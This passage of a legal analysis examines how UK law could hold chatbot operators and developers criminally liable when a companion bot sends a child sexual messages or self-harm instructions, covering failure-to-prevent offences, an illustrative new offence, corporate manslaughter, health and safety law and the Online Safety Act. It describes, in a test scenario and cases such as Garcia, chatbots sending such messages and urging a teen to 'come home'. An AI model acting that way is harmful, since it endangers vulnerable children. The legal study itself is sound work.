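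If the bot is treated as an employee, it is also unclear whose employee it is. The developer and the operator each control part of it and make money from it. A prosecutor could presumably charge both, but a developer with thousands of business customers would object that it cannot supervise every character they create.

The most serious objection is that the operator in the no-knowledge version would be convicted as if it had knowingly abused a child, although all its staff had been careful. Hilton's managers could make the same complaint about their purchasing agent, but he knew what he was doing, so at least one person in that case was guilty. An American court might also refuse to treat a program's "knowledge" as the knowledge that *Smith* requires.

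### Punishing the AI system itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider a more radical possibility, which is punishing the AI itself. They discuss cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and either no human is to blame or investigators cannot find out who is. The no-knowledge version is one such case.

They take seriously the idea of convicting the system. Strict liability offences do not require a guilty mind, so the usual objection that a program lacks one does not apply to them. A company does not literally have a guilty mind either, yet it can be convicted. A conviction could publicly condemn what happened to the victim and deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system.

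Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified. It would require radical changes to the law and could be costly, and they think that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better. Their conclusion seems right for chatbots. Any deterrent effect of deleting a program comes from the loss to its owner, and a court can impose that loss on the owner directly, without a criminal conviction. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a civil case against the company formerly called Weight Watchers over a weight-loss app that had collected young children's data without their parents' consent. The company had to destroy the algorithms it had built with the data and pay $1.5 million.

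Abbott and Sarch discuss, among other alternatives, making a designated person responsible for an AI system. An executive in that role would be in a similar position to John Park, who did not have to know about the rodents to be guilty. The rule would be fair only if the executive had the power to delay a release or shut the bot down, since even Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless.

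## The failure to prevent fraud offence as a model for chatbots

UK law can also punish a company for a junior employee's crime through failure-to-prevent offences, which do not treat the employee's guilt as the company's. An organisation commits one when someone working for it commits a listed crime, unless it had proper procedures to prevent that crime. Parliament has created these offences for bribery, helping others to evade tax, and fraud. None of them covers what a chatbot writes to a child, but a similar offence could apply to an operator whose only fault was carelessness.

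### How section 199 works

The failure to prevent fraud offence, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, has been in force since 1 September 2025. Suppose a large energy supplier employs a man to sell contracts door to door on commission, and he lies to householders about how much they will save.

His lie is the base offence, the crime that someone must commit before the company can be guilty. The Act lists the crimes that count, including fraud by false representation and false accounting. Helping someone else commit one of them also counts.

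The salesman must be associated with the company. Its employees, agents and subsidiaries are associated with it, and so is anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. A court looks at all the circumstances, so the company could not avoid liability just by making its sales staff self-employed.

The person who commits the fraud must also intend to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client he serves on its behalf. A salesman paid on commission mostly wants the money, but he earns it by winning business for his employer. In its 2022 options paper on corporate crime, the Law Commission argued that an offence of this kind should cover this case.

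The company must be large, meaning that it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A parent company counts the figures for its whole group. A small subsidiary of a large group can also be guilty if its own employee commits fraud for its benefit, so a group can't avoid liability by moving its sales staff into a small company.

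If the prosecutor proves all this, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The prosecutor does not have to show that any manager knew about the lies. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

### From bribery to fraud

Parliament first created a "failure to prevent" offence in section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, which applies to commercial organisations that fail to prevent bribery. It used the same model in the Criminal Finances Act 2017, mainly with banks, accountants and law firms in mind.

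| Offence | What the associated person must do | Intended benefit | Company's defence | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery (2010) | Bribe someone | Business, or a business advantage, for the company | Adequate procedures | None |
| Tax evasion (2017) | Help someone else to evade tax while working for the company | None required | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | None |
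| Fraud (2023) | Commit or assist a listed fraud offence | A benefit to the company or its client | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | Large organisations only |

The word "adequate" in the Bribery Act's "adequate procedures" defence caused some worry. A company needs the defence only when someone has paid a bribe, and it is hard to call procedures adequate when they failed to stop one. A House of Lords committee thought that courts would treat the word as meaning "reasonable in all the circumstances". The Law Commission preferred that Parliament use "reasonable" in any new offence.

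### How the defence has fared

Juries have rarely had to decide whether a company's procedures were good enough. The first to do so heard the case of Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff in one open-plan office. *The Jury is Out on Compliance*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, whose law firm acted for Skansen, gives the defence's account. In 2013 Skansen won two contracts worth £6 million, then paid £10,000 in bribes to a project manager who had helped it win them. The next year, a new chief executive became suspicious and began an investigation. The firm blocked a further payment of £29,000, dismissed its managing director and reported the matter to the police.

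Prosecutors charged the company even though it had stopped trading and had no assets. They said a conviction would "send a message" to the industry.

Skansen argued that a small local firm did not need elaborate rules to tell its staff not to pay bribes. It had general policies on honesty, including one on a laminated card on the office wall, and more than one person had to approve each invoice. The prosecution answered that the firm had not trained its staff, checked that they had read the policies, put anyone in charge of preventing bribery, or done anything new when the Bribery Act came in. The jury convicted in February 2018, and the judge imposed an absolute discharge, a conviction without punishment.

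Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* takes the Skansen case as evidence of a "high bar" for companies, but acknowledges that juries give no reasons. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the case sets any precedent. It is weak evidence of what a company must do, because Skansen had no specific procedures against bribery. A company with a serious but imperfect programme might have been acquitted.

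Most other companies have not contested the charge. Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, pleaded guilty over bribes for a hotel project in Abu Dhabi, and in 2016 a court ordered it to pay £2.25 million. Larger companies have usually negotiated deferred prosecution agreements. Standard Bank made the first in 2015, Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million in 2017, and Airbus agreed to pay the UK €991 million in 2020. The most recent is with Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier that used agents to seek contracts in Oman and Algeria. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, the company will pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and report annually on its anti-bribery programme for three years. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) notes that the investigation took eight years.

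These agreements show that the bribery offence can make large companies pay. But a company that signs one gives up the chance to argue that its procedures were adequate, so other companies learn little about what counts as adequate. A contested trial may eventually help clarify this. In 2025 the SFO charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribery, and Mondaq's *SFO update* (2025) noted that a trial would be the first time a jury had considered such a charge by the SFO.

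The newer offences have led to even fewer prosecutions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the tax authority has only recently brought its first prosecution of a company under the 2017 Act. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) reported in August that nobody had yet used section 199 in a publicised case, which it found unsurprising because large fraud investigations take years. When asked, the Serious Fraud Office (2026) would neither confirm nor deny that it had opened any such investigations. Clifford Chance also expects prosecutors to find the senior manager test easier to use in many cases, because they do not have to prove an intention to benefit the company.

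### The government's six principles

Ministers had to publish guidance on how to prevent fraud. Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* notes that it uses the same six principles as the earlier guidance on bribery and tax evasion. EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* lists them:

1. commitment from senior management
2. an assessment of the risk of fraud
3. procedures in proportion to that risk
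4. checks on employees, agents and partners
5. communication and training
6. monitoring and review

Morrison Foerster's *UK Government Publishes Guidance for Companies* adds that senior managers should put enough resources into prevention, and that the guidance does not prescribe one set of procedures for every company, so a standard package may not be enough. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence* says that a company cannot rely on its compulsory annual audit alone. HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* (2026) draws a similar lesson about bribery, that a company must fit its procedures to its particular risks.

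### Why section 199 does not cover the chatbot's messages

The failure to prevent fraud offence covers only listed crimes, which do not include sending sexual messages or self-harm instructions to a child. Ministers can extend the list without a new Act, but only with crimes of dishonesty, crimes similar to those already on it, and certain money laundering offences. Parliament would have to pass a new Act to add crimes against children.

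A longer list of offences would not be enough, because an associated person must have committed the crime. A chatbot performs services for its operator in the everyday sense, but it is not a person and can't commit a crime. The model's developer is a person in law and may well be associated with the operator. But nobody at the developer has committed a crime in the no-knowledge version of the test scenario.

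A longer list of offences would help if a human had set up the bot to do harm. Suppose the operator pays users who create popular characters, and one of them writes a persona to draw children into sexual conversations. That user arguably performs a service for the operator and may have committed a crime. If the crime were on the list, the operator would have to show that it had reasonable procedures for vetting characters.

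If the head of product in the known-risk version had seen the test results and then told parents that the bot could not send sexual messages, in order to sell subscriptions, that could be fraud by false representation. Under section 199, a large operator would then be guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to stop its staff from lying to customers. The same would apply if a junior marketing employee told the lie, even though that employee is too junior to meet the senior manager test. But the prosecution would be about what the company told parents, and it would fail if the company had made no promises.

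### The Law Commission's options

The Law Commission's 2022 paper set out possible new offences of failing to prevent fraud, human rights abuses, the neglect or ill-treatment of vulnerable people, and computer misuse. Parliament has since enacted the fraud offence. A narrow majority of respondents to the Commission's question had opposed any more failure-to-prevent offences for economic crime, but the main prosecuting agencies supported them.

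The Commission rejected a general offence of failing to prevent crime, because companies would have to look for every crime that anyone working for them might commit. It thought the case for an offence covering economic crime was stronger, since companies exist to make money and their staff may break the law to help them do so. It gave sexual offences as an obvious example of crimes that people are unlikely to commit in a company's interests.

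That is true of most companies, but a company that sells companionship can profit from sexual messages, as the Alien Chat case suggests. The Commission allowed for exceptions, such as a company that operates equipment for voyeurs.

The computer misuse option, which the Criminal Law Reform Now Network had recommended, is the closest of the four to online harm. But it concerns employees who break into computer systems or data, so it still depends on a human offender.

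The Commission's option for care homes is a more useful model. A care provider already commits an offence if a worker ill-treats or wilfully neglects someone and the provider's management was in gross breach of its duty of care. The prosecutor has to prove that breach. The Commission found this standard surprisingly high and understood that nobody had ever prosecuted a provider under it. Under its option, the provider would be guilty once the prosecutor had proved the ill-treatment or wilful neglect, unless the provider could show that it had reasonable procedures.

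For this offence, the Commission would also drop the requirement of an intended benefit. A care worker who hits a patient is not trying to help the company, but the company may have made violence more likely by saving money on staff. Similarly, nobody at a chatbot's operator intends a particular harmful message to raise revenue, but the operator may have saved money on testing and filters.

### What a chatbot offence would have to say

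The wording below is the author's own illustration and does not come from any bill.

> (1) An operator commits an offence if its chatbot sends a child under 16 in the United Kingdom a message that, read with the rest of the conversation,
>
> (a) is sexual, and is not education or health advice, or
>
> (b) encourages suicide or serious self-harm, or explains how to carry it out.
>
> (2) It does not matter whether any person wrote, read or intended the message.
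>
> (3) It is a defence for the operator to prove that, at the time, it had such procedures to prevent these messages as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect.
>
> (4) The court must consider the operator's age checks, its tests before release and after major changes, its monitoring of the chatbot's messages, and its response to reports.
>
> (5) The penalty is a fine.

The offence depends on what the bot sends, not on whether the child comes to harm. If it required an injury, a prosecutor would have to prove that the bot caused it, and could not charge an operator whose bot had sent forbidden content but had not yet injured a child. But a list of forbidden content needs exceptions, or the operator could commit an offence when its bot answers a 15-year-old's question about contraception.

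The court must also read each message in context. The bot in *Garcia* urged Sewell Setzer to come home to it, which sounds harmless to anyone who has not read his earlier messages.

Parliament could instead cover any chatbot message that would be a crime if an adult had sent it. The Bribery Act is a partial precedent, because it can make a company guilty of failing to prevent a bribe abroad even if the briber has too little connection with the UK to be guilty under UK law. But that briber still meant to pay a bribe. For sexual communication with a child, a court would have to imagine that a person had sent the chatbot's message for sexual gratification, so it would be simpler to list the content that the offence covers.

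Removing the guilty human is a significant change because it weakens one of the reasons for making a company prove that its procedures were reasonable. The Commission gave several reasons why this burden is fair: the prosecutor must already have proved the base offence beyond reasonable doubt, the company knows far more than the prosecutor about its own procedures, a conviction for failing to prevent a crime implies less blame than one for the crime itself, and a company cannot go to prison. In the chatbot offence the prosecutor proves only that the bot sent the message, so the first reason is much weaker. The second is stronger than usual, because the operator holds the test results, filter settings and logs. On balance the reverse burden still seems fair, provided that the penalty is only a fine.

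The Commission also criticised a draft offence on human rights abuses because a company could be guilty when its employee had neither intended nor foreseen the abuse. A chatbot offence modelled on failure to prevent fraud would have the same feature. It has to be justified by the company's fault in having poor procedures, so a careful operator must be able to prove the defence in practice.

*Smith v. California* would probably prevent a US legislature from copying this wording, unless the courts decide that a chatbot's replies are not speech.

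### What procedures would be reasonable

An operator that offers its bot only to adults would need an effective age check. One that admits 13-year-olds should use what it knows about their ages to apply stricter settings. If a child tells the bot that she is in Year 8, a reasonable system would respond to that even if her account gives her age as 19.

Testing is easier to judge because a court can look at the numbers. At the earlier rate of one harmful conversation in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 simulated conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software can run that many, so a large operator would struggle to defend a test of a few hundred. The length of the conversations matters too. The bot in the test scenario sent its messages over several weeks, and five-minute chats could miss that behaviour however many the tester ran.

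Even a good test leaves some risk, so the operator also needs to monitor the bot after release. When a parent reports a sexual message, someone should be able to restrict the character that day and then look for other children who have used it. An operator that relies on another company's model should ask for the developer's test results, but it must also test the finished bot, because the persona it added may have changed how the model behaves.

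In the no-knowledge version, an operator that had done all this would probably be acquitted, while one that had run no tests would be convicted, even though no one there knew of the danger. Most offences that English prosecutors could use today would not cover either operator.

In the known-risk version, the operator would say that its testing had worked and that the head of product had ignored the results. A prosecutor would ask why one person could do that. Skansen similarly had no documented way for staff to report concerns about senior managers without going through those managers. A reasonable procedure would require someone else's approval before the company released a bot that had failed its tests, and let the tester take the results directly to the board.

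### Should small operators be exempt?

A size threshold like the one in section 199 would exempt the developers of many companion apps. Alien Chat's membership fees, about $520,000, were far below the £36 million turnover threshold. Yet a few people can rent a language model, write some characters and reach many children.

The Bribery Act has no size threshold, and prosecutors used it against a firm with 30 staff in Skansen. Having no threshold is also better for chatbots, because the defence can already take account of an operator's size. A court might not expect a five-person company to employ a safety team, but it could expect the company to use an existing filter and read complaints. If the company cannot run a companion bot safely for 13-year-olds, it can restrict the bot to adults.

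### Paperwork, cost and vagueness

A common objection to failure-to-prevent offences is that companies respond with paperwork. GC100, a group representing the lawyers of large companies, told the Law Commission that a fraud offence would "add cost but little value". The Skansen case is some evidence for this, as the company's managing director agreed to a new anti-bribery policy and tried to pay another bribe a few days later. Much of the advice that Qureshi and colleagues draw from the case is also about keeping records. A chatbot operator could commission a long risk assessment and leave the bot unchanged.

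A prosecutor can test a chatbot in a way that nobody can test an office's attitude to bribery. An expert can run thousands of conversations with the filter on and off and measure the difference. The expert would need the version of the model that the child used, so the law should require operators to keep old versions, or at least enough records to reconstruct them.

The cost would be modest compared with that of the general offence the Commission rejected, because the operator would have to look for only a few kinds of message from one product. A related complaint about duplication is stronger. The Financial Conduct Authority told the Commission that extending the model beyond bribery and tax evasion could overlap with regulation, and a chatbot offence could overlap with Ofcom's rules for the bots covered by the Online Safety Act. Parliament could address this by letting courts treat compliance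 with those rules as evidence of reasonable procedures. The risk-assessment offence that the House of Lords considered in 2026 raises some of the same questions.

The objection that "reasonable" is vague is harder to answer. GC100 said that bribery was at least a specific kind of conduct, whereas a large company could hardly guard against every fraud by tens of thousands of employees. Harmful messages to children are closer to bribery in this respect, but operators would still have to guess what failure rate a jury would accept. Official guidance would help, especially if it gave minimum test sizes and response times. Under the 2017 Act, ministers can also approve guidance written by an industry body, as they did for the financial sector. For chatbots, someone independent of the operators should set the minimum figures.

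The offence could also discourage operators from checking their logs for harmful conversations, because reporting what they find might not protect them from prosecution. Skansen reported itself and was still prosecuted. The defence partly corrects this, because an operator that does not monitor its bot would find it hard to prove that its procedures were reasonable. Parliament could also make deferred prosecution agreements available, as it did for section 199, which would give an operator that reported the messages and fixed the bot a good chance of avoiding a conviction.

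## Corporate manslaughter and health and safety law when a child dies

Two UK offences punish an organisation for how it ran its business, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that any employee committed a crime. Corporate manslaughter requires a death and very bad management. The health and safety offence requires only that an employer exposed people to a risk and cannot show that it did what was reasonably practicable to prevent it. Either might cover the version of the test scenario in which the child dies by suicide. No court seems to have applied either offence to a chatbot, so any prediction about the operator relies on analogies with cases about building sites, hospitals and drugs.

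### What a prosecutor must prove

Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died.

The duty must be one that negligence law already imposes, in one of several settings, including the supply of goods or services. The service can be free, so a companion app without a subscription could count. The judge decides whether the duty exists. An operator would argue that English law seldom makes anyone responsible for protecting people from themselves. The prosecutor would answer that the operator did more than fail to protect the child, because its own product wrote and sent the self-harm instructions. That answer seems right, at least for a bot open to 13-year-olds.

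The prosecutor can then look at the whole organisation, including its training, supervision and systems of work. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, the prosecutor can add together the failings of several people, which was impossible in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case. A jury could therefore blame the operator for never combining what the tester and the analyst in the earlier example each knew.

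A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below what can reasonably be expected". Judges often tell juries that it must be "truly, exceptionally bad". The jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law and how great a risk of death this created, and may also consider near misses and cost-cutting. A company can be convicted even if nobody there foresaw a death, so ignorance is not a complete defence. But the government's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) rule out liability for deaths that happen despite reasonable safeguards. An operator that tested its bot carefully and found nothing should therefore be acquitted. One that had seen the harmful messages in its tests and refused to pay for a cheap filter would face a serious risk of conviction.

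Senior management's part in the breach must also be substantial. The definition of senior management is close to the one in the 2026 senior manager test, but corporate manslaughter does not require a manager to have committed a crime. The CPS says senior managers' failings need not themselves be gross, though a one-off failure may not be enough. If the head of product broke a sound release procedure once, the operator could argue that it was one person's lapse. The case would be stronger if senior staff regularly released bots that had failed their tests.

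The penalty for corporate manslaughter is a fine, with a guideline range of £180,000 to £20 million. No individual can be guilty of the offence, even as an accessory, but a manager can be charged separately with gross negligence manslaughter.

### The companies convicted so far

The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had eight employees. One of them, a young geologist named Alexander Wright, was taking soil samples near Stroud in 2008 when the unsupported sides of a deep pit collapsed on him. In 2011 the court fined the company £385,000, more than its annual turnover. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine even though it might put the company out of business.

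Most later convictions have also involved small or medium-sized firms and accidents at work. Lion Steel, fined £480,000 in 2012 after a worker fell through a roof, was a fairly large defendant, with more than 100 employees. The case closest to the known-risk version is that of CAV Aerospace, fined £600,000 in 2015 after a stack of metal crushed a worker at a subsidiary's warehouse. CAV's senior managers had received repeated warnings about the stacks.

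Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal law in healthcare* suggests that prosecutions are rare partly because the more layers an organisation has, the harder it is to identify its senior management and trace a causal chain from their decisions to the death. The Act removed the need for a single directing mind, but a large operator still has some of the advantage that Tesco had in *Nattrass*.

### Does the child's own act break the chain?

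The ordinary rules of criminal causation apply. The breach need not be the main cause of death, but it must have contributed more than minimally. If a defendant is accused of failing to protect someone from self-harm, the prosecutor must show that without the gross breach the person would have survived, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances. In the test scenario, the operator would point to other possible causes in the child's life, such as bullying or earlier depression.

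The operator would also argue that the child's decision was the only legal cause of the death. The leading case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. CCRC's *Kennedy, Simon*, a case summary by the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, traces the long series of appeals that ended with the House of Lords quashing Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. Lord Bingham reasoned that the criminal law treats informed adults of sound mind as making their own choices. The House therefore held that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug.

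Bingham expressly made exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people who are not fully responsible for their actions, but he did not set an age. Medical law offers some guidance, since English courts can overrule even a 16-year-old who refuses life-saving treatment. It would be odd to protect teenagers from their own decisions in hospital but treat a younger child's suicide as a free and informed choice. The operator could reply that children are criminally responsible from the age of ten, but a child can know that stealing is wrong without being able to make a mature decision about dying. The exception should therefore cover the 13-year-old in the test scenario, though it is much less certain to cover a 17-year-old with no mental illness.

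A victim's mental state can matter even when the victim is an adult. Bernard Rebelo's business sold a toxic chemical as a slimming aid, and Eloise Parry, a 21-year-old student with depression, died after taking an overdose. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Distinguishing capacity and autonomy* explains that the Court of Appeal quashed his first manslaughter conviction because the judge had misdirected the jury on whether her choice was free. A second jury convicted him, and the Court of Appeal upheld that conviction in *Regina v Rebelo* (2021). Rebelo's conviction helps a prosecutor in a chatbot case because his business sold to a vulnerable customer at a distance. But his product was dangerous to everyone who took it, whereas most conversations with a companion bot do no physical harm.

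The murder case *R v Wallace* offers another line of argument. Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. Fifteen months later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge, but Lady Justice Sharp (2018) held that a jury could find that the attack had caused his death, because it had forced on him a choice he would never otherwise have faced. The jury would have to be sure that the attack was a significant cause of his death and that a response like his was reasonably foreseeable. Guildhall Chambers' *Richard Smith QC secures the acquittal of Berlinah Wallace* (2018) reports that the jury at the retrial acquitted her of murder.

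A prosecutor could argue that weeks of harmful messages had similarly put the child in a desperate position. The comparison is strained because Wallace had committed a violent crime, whereas releasing a chatbot is normally lawful. The prosecutor would be safer relying on the exception for the young.

It has also become riskier for prosecutors to rely on deception. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old man whose money he wanted, and gave him strong whisky in the hope that he would die. In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal quashed Field's murder conviction, partly because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and Field's secret intention did not make that decision uninformed. The court said it would certify a point of law for the Supreme Court, so the rule may change.

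If *Field* is right, a companion bot's false declarations of love would not by themselves make an adult's suicide uninformed, but a false claim about what dying means might. If a bot persuaded someone that death would bring the two of them together, the victim would have been wrong about the act itself. Sewell Setzer's case might be an example, depending on what he thought the bot meant when it urged him to come home.

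### The hospital case

The prosecution of an NHS trust over Alice Figueiredo's death shows how hard causation is to prove even when an organisation knew of the danger. Figueiredo, aged 22, took her own life in 2015 on a psychiatric ward in east London, where she had harmed herself many times. According to Waltham Forest Echo's *Parents slam reckless NHS trust found guilty* (2025), the trust was the first in the NHS to face a corporate manslaughter charge over a patient's suicide. The jury acquitted it of manslaughter but convicted it of the health and safety offence. The Metropolitan Police's *Alice Figueiredo death* reports a fine of £565,000, plus £200,000 in costs.

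In the sentencing remarks in *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the judge said that why the jury acquitted was a matter of conjecture. The judge also had to decide whether an item that the trust had failed to keep from the patient had contributed to her death. A criminal case requires the judge to be sure, and the judge found it only "very likely" that the item had contributed.

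### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

The same difference in proof explains why a coroner can blame online content for a death when no prosecutor could. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, of which about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He said the material had probably contributed to her death in a "more than minimal" way.

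Those are almost exactly the words of the manslaughter test, but an inquest's purpose is to establish who died, and when, where and how, and there is no defendant to convict. Coroners may not word their conclusions so that they appear to decide a named person's criminal liability. Since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, their conclusions need only be more likely than not to be true. Walker did not have to decide whether any company had grossly breached a duty, or whether a 14-year-old's act could break the chain of causation. A prosecutor would have to prove the whole case from the beginning.

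An inquest can still help by making evidence public. Representatives of Meta and Pinterest had to answer questions at Molly Russell's inquest. A chatbot might also leave clearer evidence than a social media feed, since it writes to one child and the operator may have the entire conversation.

### An offence of exposing people to risk

Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, prosecutors do not have to prove that an employer caused a death. The section requires every employer to conduct its undertaking so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. Section 33 makes a breach a crime punishable by an unlimited fine.

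The prosecution does not have to prove an injury. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown anyone outside was actually in danger of inhaling them. The Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction because the possibility of danger was enough.

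*R v Chargot* (2008) followed the death of a farm worker whose dumper truck had overturned. The House of Lords held that the prosecutor need only prove that the employer had exposed someone to a risk, not identify exactly what it should have done differently. The risk must be real, not trivial or fanciful. Under section 40, the employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

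That standard is demanding because, since a 1949 mining case, courts have expected employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The filter in the earlier example cost about $111 for each harmful conversation it prevented. If some of those conversations gave children instructions for self-harm, no operator could plausibly call that cost grossly disproportionate.

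Section 3 has no mental element, so it could apply even if nobody at the operator knew of the risk. Whether the risk was foreseeable still affects what was reasonably practicable, so the operator's testing and monitoring would again be its main defence. If section 3 covers chatbots, it already does much of what a new failure-to-prevent offence would do, and it would apply even if the child had survived.

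### Does section 3 cover a chatbot?

The word "undertaking" should not be a serious obstacle, because the courts read it to mean roughly the employer's business. In *R v Mara* (1987), a cleaning company had left its electrical equipment at a shop for the shop's staff to use, and a faulty cable killed one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the company was conducting its undertaking even though its cleaners were not at work. By analogy, an operator conducts its undertaking when its bot talks to a child, even when no staff are working. The CPS notes that section 3 protects customers who use a company's services, and that employers remain responsible for work they contract out. An operator therefore could not avoid responsibility simply because another company had built the model.

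Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, it does not matter that the immediate danger is the child's own behaviour. In *Regina (Health and Safety Executive) v Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust* (Cavanagh, 2021), the court sentenced a trust that had admitted exposing vulnerable patients to a risk of self-harm on its wards for more than ten years. But hospitals control the buildings their patients live in, and many of those patients are detained, whereas a chatbot operator controls only the conversation. The operator would argue that Parliament meant section 3 for physical dangers like machinery and bacteria, not for words on a screen. No decided case seems to settle this. The self-harm instructions are the best test because they create a physical risk.

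The sexual messages are harder to bring under the 1974 Act. The Act defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition, and regulators already treat severe stress at work as a health risk, so a court could accept that weeks of sexual messages put a 13-year-old at risk of psychiatric illness. It would be less likely to treat embarrassment or distress as a risk to health.

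### Who would prosecute, and whom?

Police investigate suspected corporate manslaughter, and the CPS decides whether to charge. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, shares enforcement of the 1974 Act with local councils, which are usually responsible for businesses run from offices. The council officers who inspect shops and restaurants could therefore also be responsible for a companion-app company. They would probably need outside experts to test a language model, and might well prefer to leave the matter to Ofcom. A family needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring either prosecution itself. It might also have a very long wait. Sentencing in Figueiredo's case came more than ten years after her death.

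The 1974 Act is weaker than the 2007 Act against an operator based abroad. The 2007 Act expressly covers companies incorporated anywhere if the fatal harm happens in the UK, so a San Francisco company could be guilty over a death in Leeds. The 1974 Act has no such rule for online services. The operator would argue that it conducts its undertaking in California, and the prosecutor would argue that it exposes children to the risk in Leeds. There seems to be no decided case on this point either. Prosecutors could charge a British subsidiary instead, but only for its own part in the business. A subsidiary that just sells advertising may have had no say in what the bot could write.

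## The UK Parliament's choice in 2026 between a chatbot offence and regulation

Ofcom can fine an online service for breaking the Online Safety Act without proving that anyone committed a crime. But in early 2026 it became clear that the Act misses many chatbots. To close this gap, the government wanted to extend Ofcom's powers, while its critics in the House of Lords wanted a new criminal offence. The government won, but it has not yet used the power it obtained.

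### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available through an account on the social network X and as a separate service. In early January 2026, there were widespread reports that X users were using the Grok account to make sexual images of real people, including children, and sharing them on the site. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the investigation open.

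On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate illegal images made by the separate Grok service. The Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with each other or find by searching. The same request might produce the same image on X, but other users could come across it there. For the separate service, Ofcom was considering only whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography.

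Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in early December, almost eleven months after it began. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes still reach pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about X's duties to children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

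Police could look for the people who requested or shared the Grok images. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and since 6 February it has also been a crime to create one or ask for one. In the test scenario, the child is the one typing, so there is no other user for the police to look for.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act covers services that let people share things with other users, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. Ofcom explains that a chatbot that does none of these things is not regulated. The companion bot in the test scenario may well be unregulated, since it talks to one child at a time and need not search for anything. Its sexual messages do not bring it under the pornography rules, because those rules exempt text-only pornography. The operator could therefore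 let the bot send explicit messages to a 13-year-old without the Act requiring an age check.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover what the chatbot writes. A user-to-user service has duties about content that other users may encounter, and Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that a private chat with a bot probably does not include such content. In 2024, Ofcom said that when users design chatbots and share them on an app, anything those bots write is regulated. Rei-Anderson finds this questionable. Ofcom took a position closer to Rei-Anderson's in February 2026, when it said that the duties on illegal and harmful content do not cover a one-to-one chat that involves no searching or sharing.

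The Online Safety Act's duties on search services cover only search results, which the Act defines as responses to a request "made by the user". That definition may not cover searches that a chatbot starts without being asked. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises a similar doubt about chatbots that a social network runs itself.

| Type of chatbot | Why the Act may apply | Does it cover a text message that only one child sees? |
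|---|---|---|
| Bot built into a social network | User-to-user service | Probably not |
| Bot that a user designed and shared | User-to-user service | Disputed |
| Bot that searches the web | Search service | Only what it finds by searching, at most |
| Bot that makes pornographic images | Pornography service | No, but the operator must check ages |
| Standalone text bot with no search | It does not apply | No |

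The government's *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, July 2026) is more reassuring. It says that the majority of the chatbots children use most are already within the Act's scope, and that their providers must therefore act on both illegal content and content harmful to children. The chatbots may be in scope, but if Rei-Anderson is right, the duty to act does not follow, because the messages themselves may not be covered.

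### Baroness Kidron's three offences

Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill would have applied to a chatbot whether or not it could search or let users share things. They defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system designed to respond to users in a way that mimics a human, or to hold human-like conversations. Her clause on terrorism and national security, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, contains three offences, which can be labelled as follows:

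- **Production:** creating, supplying or making available a chatbot that produces listed content.
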